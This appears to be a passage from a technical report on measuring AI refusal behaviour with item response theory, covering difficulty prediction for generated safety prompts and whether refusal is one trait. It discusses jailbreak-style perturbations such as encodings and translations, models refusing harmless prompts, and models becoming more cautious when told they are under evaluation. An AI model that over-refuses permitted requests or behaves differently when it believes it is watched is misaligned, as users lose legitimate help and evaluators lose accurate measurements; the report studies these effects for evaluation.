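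Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject also raised the standard errors of the feature effects, typically by a factor of 1.65. Clones of one parent are more alike than two questions about biology, so an evaluator who estimates the effect of slang from 1,000 clones of 20 parents has an effective sample size much closer to 20 than to 1,000.

Estimating difficulties first and then regressing them on features works reasonably well for MMLU because 1,000 language models give precise difficulties. With 60 or 190 language models, errors from the first step would inflate the unexplained variance and make a family look more spread out than it is. Fitting everything at once avoids that in principle, but it failed on MMLU. The estimated error term had a standard deviation of 4.93, more than twice that of the difficulties, and running the program for longer reversed the sign of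 two of the nine differences between subject groups. Each of the 14,042 unrelated questions had its own error, so the errors could absorb whatever the features would have explained. Having several clones per parent makes the problem easier because differences between siblings directly estimate the within-family spread.

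## Predicting the difficulty of a prompt no model has answered

Calibration takes more work with every prompt an evaluator adds. Running all 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench on the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used would produce more than 15 million responses, each of which a judge would have to score. A generator could write another 80,000 prompts before that work was finished. If a test generates its prompts as it runs, to suit the model being tested, evaluators need to predict how hard each prompt is before any model has answered it.

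An evaluator can use a family's average difficulty as the estimate for a new clone, but only if they have already calibrated other prompts in that family. For prompts outside a calibrated family, researchers have tried training a regression on the text, asking a language model to rate the difficulty, and simulating the test-takers.

### Regression from text to difficulty

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, took the regression approach. They call it amortized calibration, because one training run covers every question the predictor later handles. Llama-3-8B processes the question, preceded by a short description of its dataset, and produces an embedding eⱼ, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A linear function turns the embedding into a difficulty:

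b̂ⱼ = w · eⱼ + c.

The weights w and the constant c are the same for every question. In a talk on the work, Truong and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. Plug-in calibration first estimates difficulties from responses, then fits the predictions to those estimates, as in the MMLU analysis. Joint calibration puts b̂ⱼ directly into the Rasch formula and finds the weights that make the observed responses most probable. The paper uses the joint method, in which a question with few responses automatically counts for less, whereas a plain plug-in regression counts imprecise and precise difficulty estimates equally.

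The data covered 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, most of which test knowledge or reasoning, though one is the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. On questions held out of training, predicted difficulties fitted the responses about as well as calibrated ones and led to similar ability estimates. As with adaptive testing, this supports the predicted difficulties as a set but doesn't show that any single one is accurate. Only 41 models answered the AIR-Bench questions, so even a difficulty calibrated directly from their responses has a standard error of at least 0.31 logits if a = 1.

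Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested embedding-based prediction on 11 datasets from the same collection. Their version gives each language model several abilities instead of one, so a question can be hard for one model and easy for another. They trained it on one dataset at a time and scored how well it ranked questions for a given model, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. It did well on new questions from the same dataset, but its scores on other datasets were much closer to 0.5. These scores overstate typical performance because they are the 90th percentile across models, so nine in ten models did no better. Its rankings of models on a given question carried over better to other datasets, but those rankings depend mostly on the models' ability.

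These results don't settle whether a new style or language behaves like a new question from a familiar dataset or like a new dataset, which a safety evaluator would want to know.

### A generator that takes difficulty as an input

Truong and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a question of a requested difficulty. It first learned from existing questions labelled with their predicted difficulties. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to how close the predicted difficulty of each new question was to the target:

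reward = −|b̂(new question) − b(target)|.

For each question, the generator writes 64 candidates and a program keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. The average gap between predicted and target difficulty was 0.12 for training targets and 0.15 for test targets, roughly a tenth of the gap without the reinforcement learning and the search.

These figures compare the target with the predictor's estimate, so they show only how closely the predicted difficulty matches the target. Suppose the predictor overestimates the difficulty of every slang prompt by one logit. The generator can then meet a target of 2 with slang prompts whose real difficulty is 1, and the reported gap will be close to zero. Both the reward and the search may make this worse, particularly for extreme targets, because a prompt can receive an extreme prediction either because it is very hard or because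 the predictor is wrong about it.

Truong and colleagues generated two sets of 1,000 prompts in the style of AIR-Bench and ran them, along with the original benchmark, on 35 language models. For the eight models they kept out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated prompts correlated at 0.81 with abilities estimated from the originals. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. More importantly, the correlation would be just as high if every generated prompt were two logits easier than requested, since that would shift all eight abilities equally. A direct test of the generator would compare each prompt's requested difficulty with the difficulty calibrated from responses to it.

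### Difficulty ratings by language models

An evaluator needs no training data to get a difficulty rating from a language model. The largest recent tests of such ratings compared them with human examinees' results on exam questions. Their findings may not transfer to safety prompts, where the test-takers are language models.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten language models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 1 to 10, where each point equals two-thirds of a unit of b. With the best of up to eight ways of asking, the rank correlation with official difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across models. The typical error was 1.40 to 2.25 points, larger than the 1.19 points that result from giving every question the average difficulty.

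Most of that excess arises because every model rated the questions as too easy, by about one point in most cases and three for OpenAI's o3. This bias is easy to correct, but even with the best possible shift and rescaling, ratings with a correlation of 0.37 would have an error of about 1.19 × √(1 − 0.37²) = 1.11 points, 7% less than the error from using the average. The correlation may be low partly because Brant and colleagues translated the questions into English and replaced figures with written descriptions.

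They also named a country in the instructions to see whether the ratings would adjust to different groups of students. The ratings changed little, and inconsistently. An evaluator who wants to know how hard a prompt is for small models, for example, probably can't find out just by naming small models in the instructions.

More capable models can be worse at rating difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (July 2026), Wang, Jiao and colleagues used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement between predicted and labelled difficulty with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large errors more heavily than small ones. On 217 test questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.197. GPT-5.4 recognized 5% of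 the hard questions as hard, compared with 43% for GPT-4.1. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, scored 0.625.

The gap between GPT-4.1 and ConvBERT is too small to mean much on 217 questions. Raising GPT-4.1's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered its score to 0.447, a bigger difference than that gap. The newer models failed much more clearly. Wang and colleagues suspect that models for which nearly every question is easy can't predict which ones students find hard, and they advise caution in using such models to write questions of a set difficulty. Very safe models might similarly rate every harmful prompt as easy to refuse, although this study doesn't show that.

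*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three estimates of question difficulty with students' results, using 21 language models and four sets of exam questions, including medical licensing questions from the USMLE. The first estimate is a model's direct rating. The second averages a model's ratings over four sets of instructions, three of which tell it to take the role of a weak, average or strong student. The third comes from fitting a Rasch model to the language models' own answers. The table gives rank correlations with the students' results, averaged over models for the two kinds of rating.

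| Exam | Direct rating | Rating averaged over roles | Models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The ratings of different models agreed with each other more than with students' results. This agreement could help an evaluator predict how difficult safety prompts will be for other models if the ratings reflect what models get wrong. Li and colleagues checked whether a model gave higher ratings to the questions it went on to get wrong. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the average was 0.56, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 0.67. If a model's ratings barely predict its own failures, there is little reason to expect them to predict those of other models.

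*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applies a similar method to safety prompts. It uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each request. A model first predicts whether it will refuse a request, states its confidence and rates the harm from 1 to 5. It then gets the same request in a fresh conversation, and the study compares its response with the prediction.

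Neither answer gives the evaluator a difficulty estimate. Harm ratings may even be inversely related to difficulty, because models refuse the most blatant requests most reliably. A predicted refusal is closer to what the evaluator needs, but it fills only one cell of the response matrix. Estimating difficulty this way would require a prediction from each of many models, which takes as many queries as giving those models the prompt. The evaluator would save only by getting shorter responses and not needing a judge.

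### Simulated respondents

Simulation uses made-up test results instead of a rating. A program produces responses from imaginary test-takers of different abilities, and the evaluator fits an item response model to the scores.

The simplest way to simulate a weak student is to tell a language model to answer like one. When Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On about three-quarters of the USMLE questions, at least 90% of the models were right, so their answers contained very little information about which questions students find hard.

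Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, trained the simulator instead. They first fine-tuned small Llama models on real students' answers, with each student's estimated ability in the prompt. They then trained the models on pairs of real answers to the same question, to prefer the answer whose score was more probable for a student of the stated ability according to a fitted item response model. To predict the difficulty of a new question, they have the trained model write answers for a large group of imaginary students, have a second model score the answers, and fit an item response model to the scores.

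This training largely solved the problem with role-play. The rank correlation between the stated ability and the score of the simulated answer was 0.77 for reading questions and 0.56 for programming problems, compared with almost zero without training. For held-out questions, predicted difficulty correlated with actual difficulty at 0.67 in reading and 0.39 in programming, with typical errors of 0.62 and 0.59.

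In reading, a much simpler method came fairly close to the simulator. Scarlatos and colleagues gave each question the difficulty of the most similar training question, as measured by embeddings, and got a correlation of 0.60 and an error of 0.68. The simulator's correlation was 0.67, but with only 49 reading questions its 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.80, so we can't conclude that the simulator is better. In programming, averaging the difficulties of the five most similar problems gave a correlation of only 0.19, though this estimate is also uncertain because there were only 50 problems.

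These results also concern human examinees, and there is less reason to simulate test-takers in safety testing. Exam boards simulate students because real ones are expensive and might leak the questions. A safety evaluator can query real models for a small fee, so a simulator would have to predict difficulty more accurately than testing a few of them would.

### GETA

In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) combined difficulty prediction, item generation and adaptive testing in a system called GETA. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, on social bias, ethics and toxicity. For each topic, they trained three networks on 5,000 existing items. One estimates a model's ability from its responses, another estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from all eight models' responses, and the third, a generator, writes an item for a given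 difficulty and discrimination. GETA then repeats the following steps for ten rounds.

1. Estimate each model's ability from its responses so far, starting with a few seed items.
2. Set the target difficulty equal to that ability, where an item is most informative.
3. Generate 100 new items close to the target for each model.
4. Give the new items to all eight models and estimate the items' difficulties from the responses.
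5. Update the model's ability, using the ten items whose estimated difficulty and discrimination came closest to the target.
6. Save the items that missed the target by more than 0.5. Once there are enough of them, retrain the generator on these items and their estimated difficulties.

Step 4 makes GETA much less circular than a generator that only has to satisfy a predictor, because the requested difficulty is a first guess that the responses can correct. But this means GETA saves no calibration effort. With 100 items for each of eight models in each of ten rounds, it generates 8,000 items for a single topic, which requires 64,000 responses if all eight models answer each item once. The guesses also seem poor. Each round produces 800 items, and retraining begins only when an average of at least 640 per round have missed the target. Since the generator evidently was retrained, about four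 in five items must have missed at some stage.

Some circularity remains. With eight test-takers, each model's responses help determine the difficulty of the items that measure it. The network that estimates difficulty was trained on responses from the same eight models, and its estimates become the labels for retraining the generator. Only the seed items tie the later rounds to the original scale. If the difficulty estimates gradually drifted upwards, the estimated abilities would rise with them, and each new item would still seem to match its target.

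Jiang, Yi and colleagues validated GETA by correlating its scores for the eight models with public safety leaderboards, with unseen items from the same datasets, and with items from other datasets. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 presumably means no correlation. GETA's average was 0.875, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 if the rescaling is linear. With eight models, a single correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.95.

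The generator contributed little. Freezing it during the test lowered the average from 0.875 to 0.868, and replacing it with a fixed pool of items lowered it to 0.859. On items from other datasets, the fixed pool did better, with 0.834 against 0.793. But replacing variational inference with maximum likelihood cut the average to 0.488, so GETA's success seems to depend mostly on how it estimates the parameters.

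The leaderboards are the most independent of the three comparisons, and GETA's scores matched them more closely than the older methods' scores did. On social bias, for example, conventional scoring ranked the smaller Llama 2 model last of the eight, while GETA ranked it first. Jiang, Yi and colleagues investigated and found biased responses from the smaller model 40% of the time and from the larger one 81% of the time, in line with one of the leaderboards. But all these comparisons concern the models' scores, so they don't show whether an item that GETA places at a difficulty of 1.5 would have that difficulty for a ninth model.

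### What prediction errors do to an ability estimate

Suppose a language model has an even chance of success on each of ten prompts, all with a = 1. The prompts give 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 units of information, so if the evaluator knows their exact difficulties, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√2.5 = 0.63 logits. Now suppose the evaluator has only predicted difficulties, whose errors have a standard deviation of s = 0.8. The average error of the predictions shifts the estimated ability by about the same amount. For n prompts of similar weight, the variance of the estimate is therefore approximately

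1/ΣI + s²/n

if the errors are independent. If every prompt has the same error, averaging removes none of it, and the variance is 1/ΣI + s². Between these extremes, errors with a correlation of ρ give

1/ΣI + s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

| Prompts | Exact difficulties | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.2 | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
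| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Independent errors add 16% to the variance whatever the length of the test, so 16% more prompts make up for them. But if the errors have a correlation of just 0.2, the standard error never falls below 0.36 logits, no matter how many prompts the test has.

Shared errors are likely when the prompts in a test have something in common that the predictor handles badly. If its training data contained no slang, it may misjudge the difficulty of all slang prompts in the same direction. The same could happen with a new language or with the clones of one unusual parent prompt. These errors do little harm when two models are given the same test, because they shift both ability estimates about equally, but they matter when models are given different tests, which a common scale is meant to make comparable.

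By the same arithmetic, a predictor with an error of 0.8 gives about as much information about a prompt's difficulty as running the prompt on six well-matched models. When a = 1, the standard error of a difficulty estimate from N models is at best 2/√N, which is about 0.8 when N is 6. Such a predictor is useful for screening 80,000 candidates, but for a few hundred prompts it would usually be better to collect the responses.

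A small trial can remove most of a shared error. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 slang prompts on 16 models of known ability, which gives each difficulty a standard error of at least 0.5 logits. If the individual predictions vary around their shared error with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average gap between predicted and calibrated difficulty has a standard error of at least √(0.8² + 0.5²)/√20 = 0.21 logits. The evaluator can then use this average gap, estimated from 320 responses, to correct the predictions for every other slang prompt.

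### Holding out families and perturbations

The usual test of a predictor, which holds out a random fifth of the prompts, is far too easy for generated prompts, because in a family of 20 clones nearly every held-out clone has other clones from its family in the training data. Suppose family averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and clones vary around their family average with a standard deviation of 0.5. A predictor that identifies the family and returns its average would explain 1.5²/(1.5² + 0.5²) = 90% of the variance. It would contain no information about what makes a prompt hard, so it might explain none of the variance on a new family.

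A fair test therefore holds out whole families, keeping each parent and all its clones on the same side of the split. It also holds out whole types of perturbation. For example, if evaluators intend to use the predictor on styles it has never seen, they should train it on paraphrases and translations and test it on changes of style.

The predictor should also be more accurate than assuming that each clone is as hard as its parent, which the evaluator has often calibrated already. If the parent is a typical member of its family, this assumption has an error of √2 times the within-family spread, or 0.71 logits for a spread of 0.5. Using the average difficulty of ten calibrated siblings reduces the error to 0.52 logits. A third option is to add the average effect of the perturbation to the parent's difficulty. For a fair comparison, the predictor should get the parent's difficulty as an input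 and predict how far the clone departs from it. That is probably much harder than predicting difficulty as a whole, since language and harm category were such weak predictors of the shifts of individual translations.

Prediction errors should be reported in logits and allow for noise in the calibrated difficulties. If those difficulties have a standard error of 0.31, a perfect predictor would still appear to have an error of 0.31, and one with a true error of 0.8 would appear to have an error of 0.86. The signed average error for each held-out perturbation is just as important, because it estimates the error shared by all prompts with that perturbation, which a correlation would hide.

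## Whether refusal behaves as a single trait

A single difficulty scale works only if one number per model accounts for that model's responses. Suppose two models are equally inclined to refuse harmful requests, but only one reads Swahili well. A Swahili clone of a prompt may then be harder for one model than for the other, and a single scale cannot give it both difficulties.

An evaluator who suspects this can give each model several abilities. In the two-trait version of the 2PL, a case of multidimensional item response theory (MIRT),

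P(safe) = σ(a_j1·θ_m1 + a_j2·θ_m2 + d_j).

θ_m1 and θ_m2 are model m's positions on the two traits, a_j1 and a_j2 show how strongly item j depends on each, and d_j is higher for easier items. If a_j2 is zero for every item, the formula is the ordinary 2PL. It also reduces to the 2PL if a_j2 is the same multiple of a_j1 for every item, since only one combination of the two traits then affects any response. Two real traits can therefore pass for one as long as every prompt draws on them in the same proportion.

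### Counting traits from responses

Most tests of dimensionality start from a table of correlations, either between items or between models' abilities on whole benchmarks. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one pattern in that table. A factor is an unobserved variable that would explain some of the correlations.

| Test | What it measures | Result expected from one trait |
|---|---|---|
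| Eigenvalue ratio | Variance along the strongest pattern, divided by variance along the second | Above 3, by a common convention |
| Parallel analysis | How many patterns are stronger than those in random data of the same size | One |
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | How much better the factors reproduce the correlations than a model with no correlations | Above 0.95 with one factor |
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | Misfit that remains, adjusted for the number of parameters | Below 0.06 with one factor |
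| Held-out likelihood | The probability that a fitted model gives to responses it has not seen | No real gain from a second trait |

The eigenvalue convention is lenient. If the first pattern explains 45% of the variance and the second explains 15%, the ratio is 3, even though 15% is not negligible. Held-out likelihood most directly tests whether a second trait improves predictions of new responses, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

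### One dominant pattern in MultiJail

The best evidence for a single trait comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined the correlations in their MultiJail responses before fitting an item response model. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. They concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism, and put all 18 harm categories on one scale. They also report a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure of 0.942 out of 1, which shows that the items share a lot of variance, but two or three broad traits could produce an equally high value.

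On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, the ratio was only 3.31, and Zhang and colleagues call the case for one trait there borderline. The ratio may be lower simply because they collected one response per prompt for XSafety and ten for MultiJail. Their simulations show that single responses badly obscure a common pattern. XSafety may also involve more than one trait, since it covers more than harmful requests. For example, it includes goal hijacking, in which a prompt tries to divert a model from its instructions. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

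The MultiJail ratio may also be too high. Sixteen of the 61 model configurations are versions of xAI's Grok, with failure rates from 5.3% to 28.1%, while no configuration from another developer failed more than 12% of the time. When one group fails far more often on nearly every prompt, its gap from the rest can account for most of the first pattern. Recomputing the ratio without Grok would show how well a single trait describes the other developers' models.

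Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the same harm categories are hardest for every configuration. Under the Rasch model, the difficulty ranking should be identical across configurations, apart from noise. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.465. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of configurations, including pairs from the same model. Requests for personal information were the easiest category for nearly all configurations. For fraud, animal abuse and bullying, the middle half of the configurations were spread over ten of the 18 ranks. Some of this disagreement is noise, because average pass rates differed by only 11 percentage points between the hardest category and the easiest. The 2PL model also allows rankings to differ, because its curves can cross. Still, models that do well in one category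 can do well in most others and yet differ in which categories are hardest for them.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors across their eight benchmarks. Using the 134 models with a valid score on every item, they estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and analysed the correlations between the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. The first factor explained about twice as much variance as the second added (47 versus 22 percentage points), which would fall short of the threshold that Zhang and colleagues used.

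The evidence that one factor is not enough is stronger than the evidence for any specific number. One version of parallel analysis retained three factors and another retained two, while RMSEA did not meet the conventional standard with any number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore firmly conclude only that there are at least two. They checked this by fitting MIRT directly to all 5,055 items that still varied among the 134 models, calibrating on four-fifths of the models and predicting the responses of the rest. Dividing each held-out log-likelihood by the number of responses and exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the responses that occurred.

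| Traits | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability of the observed response | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

The model with two traits has the lowest BIC, and its gain in held-out likelihood is far too large to be due to chance. But the second trait raises the typical probability assigned to a held-out response by only 1.4 percentage points. An evaluator who ignored it would predict most responses almost as well, and would lose accuracy mainly on the prompts that depend on it most.

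Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their first factor refusal strictness. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.77 to −0.67) with ability on the hard subset of OR-Bench, where an answer counts as success. These negative correlations don't require a second trait. Even in the one-trait MIRT fit, average loadings are about 0.9 for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench's hard subset. The negative correlations do rule out a single trait of responding safely that raises success on every prompt. A test that averages the three benchmarks without reversing OR-Bench therefore partly cancels its own signal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed it, the ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items correlated with the full ranking at 0.96 instead of 0.79.

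The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark also loads on the refusal factor. Models that refuse plain harmful requests more readily tend to do better on its stylistic rewrites too. Performance on the rewrites evidently depends on much the same trait, which is encouraging for anyone who generates clones by changing style. Rewriting can still add more difficulty for some models than for others, and the failure rates suggest that it added far more for Kimi K2.5 than for Anthropic's models.

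The other two factors are harder to interpret. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define one, which has a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC define the other, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm and which correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. But AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, so one would expect them to be on the same factor as HarmBench.

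The scoring methods may explain the grouping. AdvBench and Health-ORSC both use string matching, which searches a response for set phrases, so a model that words its refusals unusually could do badly on both, whatever the subject. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor are scored by a language model, whereas Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier and TruthfulQA uses a similarity score. If these differences are responsible for the grouping, the scoring produces some of the apparent traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names only summarize patterns in the results. Scoring all the stored responses with one method and repeating the analysis would test this explanation.

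### Safety and reasoning in BenchMIRT

A benchmark's average can hide the fact that its items depend on different traits. The research institute Ai2 looked for such differences in *BenchMIRT* (2026), which applies MIRT to the answers of 100 open-weight language models, all released by March 2025, on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Ai2 didn't label the benchmarks by purpose, but each time it repeated the analysis it found two main dimensions, which it identified as general reasoning and safety.

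The table gives correlations between models' positions on the two dimensions and their benchmark scores. The direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary, and the published signs for safety are reversed here so that a positive value means safer.

| Benchmark | Content | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| StrongReject | Harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
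| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly harmful requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Questions that invite social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous technical knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

XSTest, which combines about equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, splits between the dimensions. WildJailbreak as a whole looks like a pure test of safety, but 250 of its 2,250 prompts are harmless, and Ai2 found that those lean towards reasoning. BBQ requires keeping track of who did what in a short story, which may be why it behaves like a reasoning test. On WMDP, models score better when they don't know the answers, so more capable models score worse.

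These results seem to disagree with those from OR-Bench, where success on harmless prompts was associated with a weak tendency to refuse. In BenchMIRT, it is associated with good reasoning. The difference may come from how the prompts were chosen. Cui and colleagues filled OR-Bench's hard subset with prompts that several large models had refused, so models pass it mostly by being lenient. XSTest's harmless prompts often use a phrase with a double meaning, such as "killing" a computer process, and a model that interprets the phrase correctly has no reason to refuse. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no tests of reasoning, so a reasoning dimension had little chance to appear in their analysis. Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

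In Ai2's tests, the fitted model correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's benchmark average. However, the benchmark average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out items. The extra dimension is therefore more helpful for understanding particular prompts than for deciding which model is safer overall.

### Harmful requests on their own

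The two sets of findings would be consistent if harmful requests alone measured nearly one trait, and harmless or knowledge-dependent prompts introduced others. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of that idea in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used the responses of 81 models from the HELM Safety collection to examine whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests accounts for the scores. Three of the four relevant datasets were too easy for this test, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, was usable.

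Its 398 usable items are 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests that come with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues held out a fifth of the responses and compared models by their log-loss on that fifth. Log-loss is the average of −log(probability given to the actual response), so lower is better.

| Response model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability of the observed response |
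|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| 2PL, any item may depend on any trait | 2 | 0.287 | 75% |
| Rasch, one trait per item type | 3 | 0.263 | 77% |
| 2PL, one trait per item type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |

The first row looks unreliable. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so a properly fitted 2PL fits the training data at least as well. Yet the published AIC values imply a misfit of about 24,100 for the 2PL and 16,200 for the Rasch model. The fitting program evidently failed to find a good one-trait 2PL, so the drop from 0.470 to 0.258 greatly exaggerates the benefit of extra traits. The two Rasch rows give a fairer comparison and still show a substantial improvement, from 0.330 to 0.263.

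Most of the departure from a single trait probably comes from the copyright items. Their trait correlated with the other two at only 0.45 and 0.60, while the traits for direct and contextual requests correlated with each other at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a song's lyrics depends largely on whether a model has memorized them. Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright items were much less aligned with safety than its other items. The copyright prompts therefore introduce a separate trait because they depend on what a model knows.

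Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items. The log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with separate traits for direct and contextual requests, which means the typical probability assigned to the observed response rose from 74.6% to 75.7%. The two-trait model had the lower log-loss in all five random splits, but the splits reuse the same responses, and the comparison depends on the one-trait 2PL that had failed on the full set. They say only that some structure remains, and do not claim to have found two distinct traits.

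They found another problem with scoring all the items on one scale. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall ability, 13 items showed a difference between the developers, but only one did when each of the three item types was scored separately. This drop is suggestive at best, because the tests within each type estimate ability from the same items and so can hide real differences. It is consistent with the two developers' models having different mixtures of the traits that the single score combines.

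The evidence supports treating refusal as a single trait, with some qualifications. Harmful requests, excluding those about copyright, come close to measuring one trait on HarmBench and probably on MultiJail. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are the exceptions, though their separate factors may come from their judges. Spagliardi and colleagues assume instead that safety benchmarks target different dimensions of harm, and therefore consider it misguided to validate one benchmark against another.

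### Strictness and discernment

There is a simple reason why harmful prompts alone might look one-dimensional even if two traits are at work. Suppose each model has a strictness t, its readiness to refuse anything that looks alarming, and a discernment s, its skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Both help with harmful prompts, but strictness hurts with harmless ones:

harmful prompt: log-odds of success = s + t + d,

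harmless prompt: log-odds of success = s − t + d.

Results from a test made only of harmful prompts depend only on the sum of the two traits, s + t. They therefore fit a one-trait item response model perfectly, and no amount of such data can distinguish an AI model that tells harmful prompts from harmless ones from an AI model that is merely strict. Adding harmless prompts to the test makes it possible to separate the two traits.

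If s and t vary independently between models, with variances V_s and V_t, then ability on harmful prompts and ability on harmless ones correlate at

(V_s − V_t) / (V_s + V_t).

The correlations for OR-Bench's hard subset, which lie between −0.77 and −0.67, would make V_t five to eight times V_s. On these assumptions, models differ far more in strictness than in discernment, and a high score on a set of harmful prompts mostly reflects strictness. Measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero, so the real imbalance could be larger. The imbalance should be smaller on prompts like XSTest's, where understanding matters more. An evaluator can therefore succeed in placing harmful clones on one scale, but high scores on it can still come from indiscriminate refusal.

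### Perturbations that change the trait

Whether a clone belongs on its parent's scale depends on what the perturbation changed. If new wording makes a request look less alarming and affects all models alike, the clone is a harder item on the strictness scale, and its position there is still meaningful.

An evaluator could check whether refusal behaves as a single trait by testing a few dozen harmful prompts in each style alongside their harmless twins. If strictness is the only trait involved, a change of wording that lowers apparent harm by one logit should make a harmful prompt one logit harder and a harmless prompt one logit easier. If slang makes both kinds of prompt harder, it must be affecting something else, perhaps how well models understand the request.

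Perturbations that affect comprehension cause more trouble. Let u be a model's ability to read a language or decode a cipher, and suppose that understanding a harmful request makes compliance possible:

log-odds of success = θ − b − k·u, with k above zero.

The prompt's difficulty is b for models with an average u of 0 and b + k for newer models with an average u of 1, even though the prompt is the same and the newer models may be exactly as strict as the older ones. With k = 0.8, a pass rate of 50% would fall to 31%. Xie and colleagues' results for two of their encodings fit this pattern.

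For ordinary translations, the effect may be small. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok models' responses for signs of incomprehension. It found them in 4.0% of responses to Javanese prompts, 1.8% for Swahili and 0.6% for English. Removing these responses changed failure rates by less than one percentage point. The check would miss cases where a model misread part of a request and answered a slightly different question, so the true rates of incomprehension are probably somewhat higher.

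Added context lies somewhere between these cases. HarmBench's contextual items are the nearest available example, although they are not clones of the direct items because they contain different requests. The tendencies to refuse direct and contextual requests have a correlation of 0.785, so one accounts for 62% of the variance in the other. Predicting a model's tendency to refuse contextual requests from its tendency to refuse direct ones leaves an error of √(1 − 0.785²) = 0.62 standard deviations of ability. This error is specific to each model rather than to individual prompts, so a longer test won't reduce it.

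MIRT is hard to fit with few models, but a simpler method can find clones that don't match the rest of the test. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) reason that if one trait explains a test, models that succeed on one item should tend to succeed on the others. For each pair of items, they find the rising curve that best predicts one item's scores from the other's, calculate how much variance it explains, and attach the sign of the association. They then average these values over all of an item's pairs, and a low or negative average marks the item for human review. The method takes seconds and, in their tests on mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, worked with few models and many items. Its obvious weakness for generated prompts is that if half the test consists of clones that share an unwanted trait, their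 results will correlate with one another and the clones will appear sound.

### A tendency that can go too far

Refusal is a tendency rather than a skill, and a short instruction can change it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every prompt, estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 logits. No such instruction could add that much to a candidate's ability on a knowledge exam. The added caution may also make the model less useful.

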